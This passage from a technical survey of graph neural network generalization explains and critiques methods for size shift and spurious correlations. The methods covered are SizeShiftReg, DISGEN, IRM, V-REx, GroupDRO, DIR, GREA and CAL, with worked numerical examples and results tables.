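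This objection applies to the formula in the theorem, but the appendix on estimating densities uses a different denominator. There Bevilacqua and colleagues divide the count for each pattern by the count for all connected patterns, and in the experiments they used only patterns with exactly k vertices. This removes the sparsity problem for graphs that grow by repetition. In a chain, for example, every connected set of k atoms is a path, so the path's share is 1 at any length. A polymer made of one repeating unit would also keep the same shares as it grew, apart from the effect of its two ends.

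It does not remove the problem for a group that occurs once. Ethanol has one connected set of three heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen), and it contains the oxygen. Octanol has seven such sets, one of which contains the oxygen. The share of sets containing the oxygen therefore falls from 1 to 1/7, whereas the theorem's formula would give 1/84 for octanol. The density of the house motif in the first section, which fell by a factor of about 6,000, would fall by a factor of about five if the rest of the graph were a path. These smaller drops are still enough to mislead a classifier that has learnt a threshold at one size.

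The theorem does not apply directly to these shares. For graphs sampled from a graphon, each share is a ratio of stable quantities, as in the last column of the table of edge probabilities, but dividing by a small number magnifies errors. At p = 0.2, only about 10 per cent of triples are connected, so an error of 0.01 in the triangle density can become an error of about 0.1 in the share.

Bevilacqua and colleagues also tested their models on four molecule and protein datasets (NCI1, NCI109, PROTEINS and DD), using the previous section's size split (smaller half against largest tenth). They say these data violate their causal model and suggest that each dataset may need its own account of how its graphs change with size.

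### Learning invariance from coarsened graphs

Another approach keeps the GNN's architecture and trains it to respond in the same way to graphs of different sizes. *SizeShiftReg* (Buffelli, Liò and Vandin, 2022) produces the different sizes by coarsening the training graphs. A coarsening algorithm divides a graph's vertices into clusters, replaces each cluster with one vertex, and joins two of the new vertices if any edge ran between their clusters. Each new vertex gets the sum, maximum or mean of the attributes in its cluster. With a ratio r of 0.8, a graph of 20 vertices becomes one of 16.

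The GNN then processes the original and the coarsened graph. The two have different numbers of vertices, so nobody can match their vertex vectors one to one. Instead, the method compares the two sets of vectors as distributions, using the central moment discrepancy (CMD), which adds up the differences between their means, their variances and their higher moments up to the fifth. The training loss is

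L + λ Σⱼ Σᵢ CMD(f(Gᵢ), f(Gᵢ coarsened to ratio rⱼ)),

where L is the ordinary classification loss and f gives the vertex vectors. The penalty makes each training epoch about 50 per cent longer and adds nothing to the cost of prediction. It acts before the readout, so equal distributions lead to equal graph vectors under a mean readout, while a sum would still grow with the number of vertices.

The method needs no graphon, but it assumes that coarsening preserves the properties that determine the label. If the algorithm merges two neighbouring atoms in a ring of six, the result is a ring of five, and the penalty pushes the network to represent the two rings similarly. Buffelli and colleagues also state that some property must determine the label regardless of size, and that they expect little benefit if small graphs lack the information needed to classify large ones. Their coarsened graphs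 are 10 or 20 per cent smaller than the originals, while the test graphs are on average three to nine times larger than the training graphs, so the network has to extend what it learns from a small reduction in size to a large increase.

Buffelli and colleagues measured the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction and suits data with unbalanced classes. The scores below are averages over 50 runs, including those for the density models, which they ran again because the original ten-run results varied so much.

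| Model | NCI1 | NCI109 | PROTEINS | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GIN with SizeShiftReg | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| One-hot densities | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Densities with GIN | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Densities with RPGIN | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The penalty raised the average score of all three GNNs tested (GIN, GCN and PNA, which combines several ways of aggregating neighbours) on all four datasets. The average relative improvements were 21, 30 and 22 per cent, but the starting scores are so low that the coefficient rose by only about 0.05. The gain of 0.02 for GIN on DD is close to its standard error, while the gain of 0.11 on PROTEINS is several times its standard error. PROTEINS is also the dataset on which Buffelli and colleagues chose λ and the coarsening ratios, using validation graphs from the smaller half.

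No density model is consistently better or worse than GIN with the penalty. Plain GIN scored 0.25 on NCI1 in the ten runs of 2021 and 0.19 in the 50 runs of 2022, a larger difference than the penalty makes on the same data. It is hard to rank methods this close together on these four datasets.

Some networks are very sensitive to the choice of ratio. With the single ratio 0.5, GIN scored 0.07 on NCI1, compared with 0.19 without any penalty. It scored 0.08 when ordinary spectral clustering replaced the coarsening algorithm, a change that affected PNA much less. Results on social networks from the music service Deezer are more encouraging. Buffelli and colleagues kept the settings from PROTEINS, and GIN still rose from 0.55 to 0.61 and GCN from 0.49 to 0.59.

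### Separating size from the task

SizeShiftReg makes the vertex vectors of two sizes resemble each other. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks through Disentangled Representation Learning*, instead let the network represent size and try to keep that information away from the classifier. Their method, DISGEN, begins with a GNN trained in the ordinary way and an explanation tool that scores each edge by how much its removal would change the prediction. With these scores it makes two altered copies of every graph:

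- One copy loses its most important edges. It has as many vertices as the original but is meant to have a different label.
- The other loses its least important vertices. It is smaller, and DISGEN removes fewer vertices if the prediction changes.

A shared GNN feeds two encoders, which produce a size vector s and a task vector t. The original graph's size vector should be similar to the equal-size copy's and different from the smaller copy's. If c₁ and c₂ are its cosine similarities to these two vectors, respectively, the loss is −log(exp(c₁) / (exp(c₁) + exp(c₂))). The classifier must also predict the original label from the task vectors of both the original and the smaller copy. At test time it uses only t.

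A third loss discourages the encoders from storing the same information. Huang and colleagues stack the hidden vectors behind t and s for a batch of graphs into matrices Hₜ and Hₛ, find the linear map P that best predicts Hₛ from Hₜ, and compute the remaining error D = ‖HₜP − Hₛ‖. The loss is 1/D², so training favors task vectors from which size is hard to predict.

A large D does not establish separation. If the task feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 and the size feature is its square, the best linear map is zero and D is as large as it can be for that size feature, yet the task feature determines the size feature completely. Multiplying Hₛ by ten also multiplies D by ten without changing the information in either matrix, so something else in training has to limit the scale. Huang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a close linear fit near some point rules out separation,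 but they only argue that separation becomes more likely as D grows.

The altered copies also depend on the first GNN. If that network predicts from a spurious subgraph, the explanation tool will mark the spurious edges as important, and the smaller copy will retain them.

Huang and colleagues tested DISGEN with the same kind of size split on BBBP (molecules labeled by whether they pass from the blood into the brain), PROTEINS, NCI1 and Graph-SST2 (sentences labeled by sentiment). Their column of average improvements mixes absolute and relative gains, so the table below gives averages recomputed from the scores for each dataset, in points of F1 (a measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall).

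| Network | SizeShiftReg | Subgraph method of Chen and colleagues | DISGEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | +1.43 | +3.81 | +6.64 |
| GIN | +1.58 | +2.63 | +3.34 |
| Graph transformer | −0.55 | +0.43 | +4.50 |

DISGEN has the largest average gain with every network, and its lead is widest with the graph transformer, a GNN that weights neighbours by attention. The gain varies by dataset; with GIN, it was 7.28 points on BBBP and 0.17 on Graph-SST2. On NCI1, DISGEN's best score for large molecules was only 45.54.

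The largest gain was 10.70 points, for GCN on PROTEINS, although the unmodified GCN scored no worse on large proteins (72.71) than on small ones (71.74). These scores are not strictly comparable because class proportions differ between the two test sets, but they give little reason to attribute the whole gain to the removal of size information. The standard deviations reported for the large proteins are also puzzlingly small. They lie between 0.01 and 0.31, yet the test set has only 112 graphs, so a single changed prediction would move F1 by about half a point or more. Either the deviations are on another scale or the runs were nearly identical, and leads of a point or two deserve caution.

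### Sampling larger graphs, and labels that depend on size

A more recent method uses graphons to make training data instead of features. *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026), a study of networks meant to work across many graph datasets, estimates one graphon for each class from the training graphs. It then samples new graphs from each graphon, on average twice as large as the originals, and adds them to the training set with that class's label. Adding 1 per cent of such graphs consistently reduced the test error when the gap between training and test sizes was largest. The study also tried adding 1 to 5 per cent on three real datasets: scientific collaborations, film casts and Reddit discussions. Unlike coarsening, this method gives the network examples that differ from the originals in the same direction as the test graphs. But it still assumes that one graphon describes a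 class at every size, so with molecules, the larger the graphs it added, the denser they would be.

All these methods aim for predictions that do not change with graph size, which is wrong for labels that depend on size. *GraphUniverse* (2025) includes the task of counting triangles, with training graphs of 50 to 200 vertices and test graphs of up to 700. GIN solved the task at the training sizes but failed on the larger graphs. Two other networks maintained their performance: GPS, which adds attention across the whole graph, and NSD, which learns how to transform the information passed along each edge. Subgraph densities alone could not solve this task, because two graphs of different sizes can have the same triangle density but very different numbers of triangles. To recover the count, a model would have to multiply the density by the number of vertex triples, which depends on the size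 that an invariant representation discards.

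## Penalties for differences between environments

SizeShiftReg and DISGEN alter the training graphs and compare the network's responses to the different versions. Three older methods, IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO, compare the environments already in the training data. They change only the training loss, so they work with any network and are not specific to graphs. Much of the evidence about them comes from experiments on images.

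One example illustrates all three. It has two classes with noisy labels, as in the PIIF case above, and two environments of equal size. The motif matches the label 75 per cent of the time in both environments. The base matches the label 90 per cent of the time in environment 1 and 70 per cent in environment 2. On the pooled data the base matches the label 80 per cent of the time, so ERM selects it over the motif.

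### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, split the predictor into a representation Φ and a classifier w that acts on it. They look for a Φ on which a single w is optimal in every training environment:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ arg min over w̄ of Rₑ(w̄ ∘ Φ) for every e,

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. For the usual losses, the best classifier predicts the average label given the representation. The constraint therefore holds when E[Y | Φ(G) = h] is the same in every environment, for each value h that the environments share.

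The two classes are coded as −1 and 1. If Φ keeps only the base, the average label for a base typical of class 1 is 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.4 in environment 2, so no single classifier is optimal in both. If Φ keeps only the motif, the corresponding average is 0.5 in both environments and the constraint holds. The constraint also holds if Φ keeps nothing, but the loss is then higher.

This is a two-level problem, because checking the constraint for one candidate Φ means finding the best classifier in every environment. Measuring how far w is from each environment's best classifier doesn't work well as a penalty. If Φ shrinks a spurious feature almost to zero, the best classifier compensates with an enormous weight, so the distance grows as Φ approaches the right answer. Arjovsky and colleagues instead fix the classifier at the number 1, let Φ produce the prediction itself, and penalize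 the slope of the loss:

minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)²] over Φ.

The slope is zero in an environment if scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss there. With the squared loss ½(prediction − Y)², a rule that outputs a or −a according to the base has slopes a² − 0.8a and a² − 0.4a in the two environments. Both are zero at a = 0, but otherwise the first is zero only at a = 0.8 and the second only at a = 0.4, so no other value removes the penalty. A rule that uses the motif instead has zero slope in both environments at a = 0.5. Most papers that report results for IRM use this practical version, called IRMv1.

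Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which color corresponds to the base. The digit's shape matches the label 75 per cent of the time. Color matches it 80 and 90 per cent of the time in the two training environments, but only 10 per cent of the time in the test set. On the test images, ERM scored 17.1 per cent and IRM 66.9 per cent. A rule based on shape alone can score at most 75 per cent.

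### V-REx and the variance of the risks

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalize differences between the losses themselves. Their method, V-REx, minimizes

mean(R₁, …, Rₘ) + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

over m environments. The original formula has the sum of the risks in place of the mean, which only rescales β. The table applies it to the example, with the error rate as the risk.

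| | Base | Motif |
|---|---|---|
| Error in environment 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Error in environment 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Mean error | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0 |
| V-REx objective, β = 2 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| V-REx objective, β = 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The penalized objective is 0.20 + 0.01β for the base and 0.25 for the motif, so the choice switches to the motif once β exceeds 5 (or 10 if the risks are summed). The switch is more gradual if intermediate rules are available. A rule that follows the base on a random share q of the graphs and the motif on the rest has a mean error of 0.25 − 0.05q and a variance of 0.01q². The best share is 2.5/β, so the optimal mixture still follows the base on half the graphs at β = 5 and on a tenth of them at β = 25.

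"Extrapolation" in the title refers to a related objective that Krueger and colleagues call MM-REx. It minimizes the largest weighted sum of the risks, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. With weights of −1 and 2, the base's risk becomes 2 × 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.50. This equals its error in an environment where the base matches the label 50 per cent of the time, the next step after 90 and 70 per cent. The method thus protects against larger shifts in the same direction as those in the training data.

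Equal risks are the wrong goal when some environments are inherently harder. Suppose a second laboratory makes more measurement errors, so that predicting from the motif has an error of 0.10 in one environment and 0.30 in the other. Guessing has an error of 0.50 in both, so its variance is zero, and it scores better than the motif under V-REx once β exceeds 30. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and found that V-REx performed poorly on simulated regression tasks with unequal noise, where IRM did well. IRM's advantage carries over only partly to classification. In regression, extra noise can leave the average label unchanged, but with two classes, a laboratory that mislabels more compounds also changes the average label given the motif, which violates IRM's constraint too.

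### GroupDRO and the worst environment

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

minimize max over g of E[ℓ(f(G), Y) | group g] over f.

In the example, the highest error is 0.30 for the base and 0.25 for the motif, so GroupDRO selects the motif with no weight to tune. This depends on the base being worse than the motif in at least one training environment. If the base matched the label 90 and 80 per cent of the time, its highest error would be 0.20 and GroupDRO would select it instead. V-REx would still select the motif, but only for β above 40. On Colored MNIST, which has these rates, Krueger and colleagues report 22.3 per cent accuracy for GroupDRO and 68.7 for V-REx. They note that some scores in this comparison came from tuning on the test set, so the gap between the objectives is more informative than the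 exact figures.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, identified another limit. If a large network fits every training example, its loss is near zero in every group, so minimizing the largest group loss has no advantage over minimizing the average. When networks were trained to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, ERM and GroupDRO both had 41.1 per cent accuracy on the worst group of test images. A much stronger penalty on the network's weights prevented a perfect fit, and accuracy on that measure was then 37.8 per cent for ERM and 86.7 per cent for GroupDRO. On a dataset of birds, GroupDRO scored 17 points higher than ERM even with ordinary regularization, so a perfect fit does not always remove the benefit.

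The other two penalties have the same problem. If the loss is close to zero in every environment, its variance across environments and the slope in IRMv1 are also close to zero. Most of Chen and colleagues' networks fitted the Spurious-Motif training graphs almost perfectly, so any of the three penalties would have little effect on them.

Sagawa and colleagues also defined their groups differently from the environments in this section. Each group combined a label with a spurious attribute, such as blond men. The graph equivalent would be "house attached to a wheel", and a classifier that relied on the usual pairing of house and tree would misclassify that whole group. Such groups give a far stronger signal than two environments in which the pairing occurs at different rates, but defining them requires already knowing which attribute is spurious.

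### What can serve as an environment

Graph datasets are usually divided into environments by size range, scaffold or assay. Each division exposes only the features that differ between its environments. Comparing two size ranges can show that a size-dependent feature is unstable, but if both ranges contain the same mixture of scaffolds, the comparison cannot show whether scaffold-dependent features are stable.

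Scaffolds can also divide the data too finely. If only ten molecules share a scaffold, the measured error rate of a rule whose true error rate is 0.25 has a variance of about 0.019 from chance alone, nearly twice the variance that distinguished the base from the motif in the example. Assays usually contain more molecules, but the reliability of their labels may differ from assay to assay, which is the situation in which V-REx goes wrong.

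Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a random split provides no environments, because both halves follow the same distribution. In the example, the base would match the label about 80 per cent of the time in each half. With 1,000 graphs per half, chance alone would produce an average variance of about 0.00008 for the base and 0.00009 for the motif, so the penalty would very slightly favor the base.

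Splitting the data on an arbitrary variable creates real differences between environments but can destroy the invariance that the method needs. Suppose one environment contained the compounds that chemists selected for further study and the other contained those they dropped. Chemists mostly select active compounds, so compounds with the motif would be active far more often in the first environment than in the second, and the motif would look like an unstable predictor of activity.

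These penalties can't be applied when the training data have only one environment. In the edge-probability task of the first section, all the training graphs have 80 vertices, so there is no second size to compare, and Bevilacqua and colleagues list IRM as not applicable. Their density representations don't need a second size because they assume a graphon model, which provides the missing information.

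### Too few environments

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the model is linear and there are enough training environments that differ sufficiently. If the data have d features and Φ keeps r independent combinations of them, the theorem requires more than d − r + d/r environments. There are 21 connected patterns with five vertices, so a linear model that reduced their densities to three combinations would need at least 26 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a version for nonlinear models, but two environments were enough on Colored MNIST, and they expect this to be common.

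Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold in a simpler model. In their model, invariant and spurious features follow normal distributions whose means depend on the label, and only the distributions of the spurious features change between environments. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more environments than spurious features. With an equal number of environments or fewer, its solution relies on spurious features.

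With two spurious features and two environments, IRM can choose the spurious features over an invariant one. In this example, the noise has variance 1 everywhere. In environment 1, the first spurious feature averages 2 for one class and −2 for the other, and the second averages 1 and −1. In environment 2, the two features swap these averages. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum averages 3 and −3 in both environments, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both and satisfies IRM's constraint. If the invariant feature averages 1 and −1, the sum predicts the label better, and IRM will choose it. In a test environment where both spurious correlations reverse, the sum predicts the wrong class.

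The penalty can rule out spurious features only if there are more environments than spurious features, because each environment adds one equation that the weights on those features must satisfy, and each feature adds one weight that can be adjusted to satisfy the equations. Molecules have many candidate spurious features, such as size, ring count, degree and the frequency of each element, so dividing a dataset into a few size ranges is unlikely to give enough environments.

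### Nonlinear networks and distant test data

For nonlinear models such as GNNs, Rosenfeld and colleagues obtained a more pessimistic result. They construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the best invariant one on data resembling the training environments and like ERM's solution everywhere else. Its penalized training loss is nearly optimal, so minimizing that loss does little to rule it out. If the test environment is far enough from all the training environments and reverses the spurious correlations, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. Similar results hold for V-REx and other alternatives to IRM.

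The construction proves that such a predictor exists, but does not prove that training would find it. IRM's success on Colored MNIST, where the test correlation was reversed, suggests that training sometimes avoids it. The test images there, however, had the same digits and the same two colors as the training images, in different proportions. Larger graphs can lie entirely outside the range of the training data, and Bevilacqua and colleagues cite the existence proof as a reason to expect IRM to fail on them.

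Kamath, Tangella and colleagues showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the practical version of IRM can fail even with unlimited data and environments. Their setting has two binary features, equivalent to a motif and a base. The motif matches the label 90 per cent of the time, while the base matches it 80 and 75 per cent of the time in the two training environments and 10 per cent of the time in the test set. The table gives the squared loss of the best solution under each objective. "Scalar IRM" requires the slopes in IRMv1 to be exactly zero.

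| Objective | Base matches 80% | Base matches 75% | Test, base matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Scalar IRM does worse than ERM on the test environment because one slope per environment is a weak constraint. Both slopes are zero at its solution, even though the solution still depends on the base: it outputs about 0.96 for the motif's class when the base agrees and 0.29 when it disagrees. Each slope is a linear function of the base's match rate, so if it is zero at two rates, it is zero at all of them, and more environments of this kind add no further constraint.

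All three solutions predict the motif's class for every input, so they have the same accuracy and the failure affects only the confidence of their predictions. The failure also requires fairly clean labels. For rules that treat the two classes symmetrically, algebra shows that a false solution of this type exists only if the motif's class differs from the label less than about 15 per cent of the time. In the example above they differ 25 per cent of the time, so the failure does not arise.

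Kamath and colleagues add that IRM is extremely fragile with finite samples. A motif that matches the label 75 per cent of the time in both environments might match it 74 per cent of the time in one sample and 76 per cent in the other, and a strict constraint would then exclude the motif. A penalty allows small differences, but λ has to be large enough to exclude the base and small enough to keep the motif.

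### Two graph sizes in training

Bevilacqua and colleagues ran a version of the edge-probability task to which IRM can be applied. The training graphs have 70 or 80 vertices, with each size as an environment, and the test graphs have 140.

| Network | Without IRM | With IRM |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| GCN | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| PNA | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The standard deviations across runs are between 0.08 and 0.13, so a gain of 0.01 is negligible.

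The second size did not help because the mean-degree rule from the first section works at both training sizes. At 70 vertices, the three classes have mean degrees of about 13.8, 34.5 and 55.2, not far below their values at 80, so cut-offs at 25 and 47 label nearly every graph of either size correctly. The rule is therefore invariant across the training environments even though it depends on size. To separate the upper two classes at 70 vertices, its upper cut-off must lie below about 55, so it mislabels the whole middle class at 140 vertices and scores at most two-thirds. GIN's averages are close to this limit, but the spread between runs suggests that not every run followed such a rule.

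The networks trained without IRM already classified the training graphs almost perfectly, so the penalty probably had little left to reduce. A more general argument from Krueger and colleagues also applies here: under pure covariate shift, the full input already satisfies IRM's constraint, so there is no reason to expect IRM to beat ERM.

Bevilacqua and colleagues also tried IRM on their block-model task, in which the test graphs differ from the training graphs in both size and vertex color. With training sizes of 14 and 20, GIN scored 0.66 without IRM and 0.64 with it. With sizes of 20 and 30, it scored 0.74 without IRM and 0.75 with it, so larger training graphs helped GIN more than the penalty did. GCN's score rose with IRM, from 0.55 to 0.65 for the smaller sizes and from 0.73 to 0.84 for the larger ones, but the standard deviations are close to 0.2. The two training environments had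 the same color proportions, so comparing them could not have revealed that color was unreliable.

GNNs may present a further difficulty, which *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes for the classification of single vertices. In the paper's model, a vertex's label depends on the features of vertices up to a fixed number of steps away, and the network has to learn that distance as well as which features to use. The paper proves for a simplified linear GNN that IRMv1 and V-REx do not determine the distance, and that some solutions to both objectives use spurious features. Both methods can find the invariant solution in the same model without the graph. On vertex-classification benchmarks with concept shift, ERM averaged 59.57 per cent, IRM 59.46 and V-REx 59.83. Wang and colleagues raised the average to 60.89 by also making the representations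 of same-class vertices from different environments similar. Their proof does not cover whole-graph labels, where a readout combines all the vertices, but a graph classifier also has to learn how far to pass information.

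## Learning an invariant subgraph by swapping the rest of the graph

DIR (discovering invariant rationale), the method that Wu and colleagues tested on Spurious-Motif, creates its own environments, whereas the penalties in the previous section compare environments already in the training data. DIR splits each training graph into an estimated invariant subgraph and a remainder, and pairs the invariant subgraphs with remainders from other graphs. It then penalizes differences in loss between remainders, much as V-REx does between environments.

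### How DIR works

DIR has an extractor, an encoder and two classifiers. A training step runs as follows:

1. The extractor, a GNN, computes a vector zᵢ for each vertex. The score of the edge between vertices i and j is σ(zᵢ · zⱼ), where the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
2. The fraction r of edges with the highest scores, together with their end vertices, forms the estimated invariant subgraph ĉ. The other edges form the remainder ŝ.
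3. The remainders go into a memory bank. DIR draws one from the bank and pairs it with the invariant subgraph of every graph in the batch.
4. The encoder, a second GNN with a readout, turns ĉ and ŝ into two separate vectors. From these, the classifier Φ_c computes one score per class for ĉ, and Φ_s does the same for ŝ.
5. DIR combines the scores class by class: joint score = Φ_c(ĉ) × σ(Φ_s(ŝ)).

Let R(ŝ) be the average loss of the joint scores when all the invariant subgraphs are paired with the same remainder ŝ. The two training losses are

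L_DIR = mean of R(ŝ) + λ · variance of R(ŝ), taken over the remainders, and

L_S = average of ℓ(Φ_s(ŝ), y), where y is the label of the graph that ŝ came from.

L_DIR updates the extractor, the encoder and Φ_c, with the factor σ(Φ_s(ŝ)) held constant. L_S updates only Φ_s. At test time, DIR predicts from Φ_c(ĉ) alone.

DIR encodes a house and a wheel separately and combines them only by multiplying their scores, so it never builds a recombined graph.

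### One graph through a training step

One example is a house attached to a tree in Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9, where 90 per cent of houses are attached to trees. The average training graph has 35.4 edges and r is 0.25, so ĉ has about nine edges. A house has only six, so even a perfect extractor has to include a few edges from the base. We ignore these extra edges here and treat ĉ as the house and ŝ as the tree.

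Suppose Φ_c gives the house class a score of 2 and the cycle and crane classes 0. Φ_s has learnt which class usually goes with each base, so it gives that class 2 and the others −2. The sigmoid turns Φ_s's scores into factors of 0.88 and 0.12.

| Remainder paired with the house | Joint score for "house" | Probability of "house" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own tree | 1.76 | 74% | 0.30 |
| A wheel, which usually goes with the crane | 0.24 | 39% | 0.95 |
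| A ladder, which usually goes with the cycle | 0.24 | 39% | 0.95 |

Wu and colleagues explain the multiplication by saying that the invariant branch learns little from a usual pairing, because the loss is small, and more from an unusual one, because the loss is large. The gradients don't simply follow the losses, because the factor that shrinks a score also shrinks its gradient. The gradient on the house score has size 0.23 with the tree but only 0.07 with the wheel. With the wheel, the largest effect is on the crane score, which training pushes down with a gradient of 0.27. The swap therefore counteracts the wheel mainly by making the invariant branch more certain that a house is not a crane.

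If Φ_c recognizes the other two motifs equally well and all three are equally common, R(ŝ) is (0.30 + 0.95 + 0.95)/3 = 0.73 for the wheel. It has the same value for the tree and the ladder, so the variance is zero.

### When the extractor selects the tree

If the extractor selects the base instead, the motifs become the remainders, and the swaps exchange motifs between graphs. Each swapped pair keeps the label of the graph that supplied ĉ, so a tree from a house graph is still labeled "house" when it is paired with a crane. Actually attaching a crane to that tree would produce a graph whose correct label is "crane".

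With the same scores as before, but with Φ_c now reading the base and Φ_s the motif, the objective is as follows.

| | Extractor selects the motif | Extractor selects the base |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Variance of the risk | 0 | 0 |

The mistake does not show up in the variance because each R(ŝ) covers the same invariant subgraphs with the same labels. The base therefore predicts the label 90 per cent of the time, whichever motif accompanies it. The swap keeps this rate constant, whereas in V-REx the environments come from the data and the rate can differ between them.

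The mean risk favors the motif, but only because the motif fits the training labels better, and ordinary training loss favors it for the same reason. Φ_s soon learns to predict the label perfectly from the discarded motifs. This is the clearest evidence of the extractor's error, but it doesn't correct the extractor because L_S updates only Φ_s.

An early mistake in selecting the subgraph may also last. Wu and colleagues observed that the extractor changes mostly early in training, while the variance penalty is rising. After that, the selected subgraphs hardly change, and training mainly improves the classifier.

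Under PIIF, the objective can be lower for the wrong subgraph even with unlimited data. In the earlier example with noisy labels, where the base predicts the label better than the motif, both choices again have zero variance and the base has the lower mean risk. Under FIIF, the motif and the base can do equally well on both parts of the objective. This happens if every house in the training set is attached to a tree and each of the other motifs is also always paired with its own base. Both cases agree with the claim by Chen and colleagues that DIR has no guarantee under either FIIF or PIIF.

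Wu and colleagues' theorems are consistent with this claim. They show that the true rule satisfies the objective when C is given, and that it is the only such rule if exactly one subgraph can serve as C. The interventions in these proofs replace the true S, whereas the algorithm replaces whatever the extractor did not select as C. The proofs do not guarantee that training will correct a wrong split.

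### DIR's own tests

Wu and colleagues compared DIR with ERM and with a version of DIR without the variance term (λ = 0). The HIV scores are ROC-AUC and the others are accuracy, all in per cent.

| Method | Spurious-Motif, balanced | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | Graph-SST2 | HIV molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.99 | 33.61 | 81.44 | 76.20 ± 1.14 |
| DIR without variance term | 45.87 | 37.12 | 81.74 | 76.05 ± 0.86 |
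| DIR | 47.03 | 39.87 | 83.29 | 77.05 ± 0.57 |

At b = 0.9, DIR gains 6.26 points over ERM, but it also gains 4.04 points on the balanced data, where motif and base have no association to break. From the balanced data to b = 0.9, ERM drops 9.38 points and DIR drops 7.16, so DIR removes less than a quarter of the drop that the pairing causes in ERM. DIR's score of 39.87 at b = 0.9 is also not far above the 33.3 expected from guessing.

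The fixed fraction r probably contributes to these low scores. The test graphs average 131.1 edges, so the extracted quarter contains about 33. If the motif is a house, about 27 of these must come from the base, however good the edge scores are, compared with about three in training. The larger test graphs change the composition of the extracted subgraph, the part of the input that DIR is supposed to keep stable.

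At b = 0.9, the method gains 3.51 points without the variance term and another 2.75 with it, which suggests that most of the gain comes from the rest of the method. The variance term helped at all four levels of bias, but it is hard to say why, because its weight λ was only 0.01 on this dataset. The risks of different remainders would need a standard deviation of about 3 for the term to add 0.1 to the loss, and guessing among three classes has a loss of only 1.1.

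On the HIV molecules, DIR's gain of 0.85 is inconclusive given the spread between runs, and without the variance term DIR scored slightly below ERM. The experiment used the standard split, in which molecules average 25.3 atoms in both the training and test sets, so it does not test a change in molecule size.

Wu and colleagues also tested Φ_s, which predicts from the discarded edges alone. On Graph-SST2, where DIR discards 40 per cent of the edges, Φ_s scored 81.14, almost as much as ERM on the whole graph, so the kept and discarded edges evidently both carry information about sentiment. DIR can therefore pair praise from one review with complaints from another and still treat the complaints as irrelevant. On the HIV molecules, Φ_s scored 51.13, close to chance, so the discarded fifth of the bonds had little predictive value by themselves.

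### Mixing vectors in GREA and CAL

DIR combines its two parts only as class scores. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations*, combine them as vectors. Their method, GREA, scores vertices instead of edges. One GNN gives each vertex v a weight mᵥ between 0 and 1, and another computes its vector hᵥ. The graph then has two vectors:

invariant part = Σ mᵥhᵥ, remainder = Σ (1 − mᵥ)hᵥ.

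GREA adds the invariant vector of one graph to the remainder vector of every other graph in the batch, and trains the classifier to predict the first graph's label from each sum. It also trains the classifier on the invariant vector alone, which it uses at test time. A penalty keeps the average weight near a chosen value γ. Because GREA adds vectors instead of encoding each subgraph again, it takes much less time per batch than DIR.

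With GIN on the HIV molecules, GREA had a ROC-AUC of 79.32, which fell to 77.70 when Liu and colleagues removed the swaps. DIR scored 75.33. The swaps raised the average score on all seven molecular datasets, with both GIN and GCN. The comparison does not measure how much GREA gains over ordinary training, because it includes no GIN or GCN trained by plain ERM.

GREA's second GNN runs on the whole graph before the split. After a few rounds of message passing, the house's vertex vectors also contain information about the tree next to it, and replacing the tree's remainder vector does not remove that information. Liu and colleagues see this context as an advantage and argue that DIR loses it by cutting the graph into separate pieces. They may be right for a property that depends on neighbouring atoms, but the same context can carry a spurious association into the part that GREA treats as invariant.

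Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, justify swapping with a formula from causal inference, the backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(C)) = Σₛ P(Y | C, S = s) P(S = s).

Among the training houses in the example, the tree base has a weight of 90 per cent. The adjustment instead weights each base by its overall frequency, one third. CAL (causal attention learning) approximates the sum by pairing causal and trivial parts at random. It gives every vertex and edge two attention weights that add up to 1, one for the causal part and one for the trivial part. CAL does not fix a fraction r, so a small motif in a large graph can receive a small share of the weight.

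The training loss has three terms:

- The classifier must predict the label from the causal vector.
- A second classifier must give every class the same probability when it sees only the trivial vector.
- A third classifier must predict the label from the causal vector plus the trivial vector of a randomly chosen graph.

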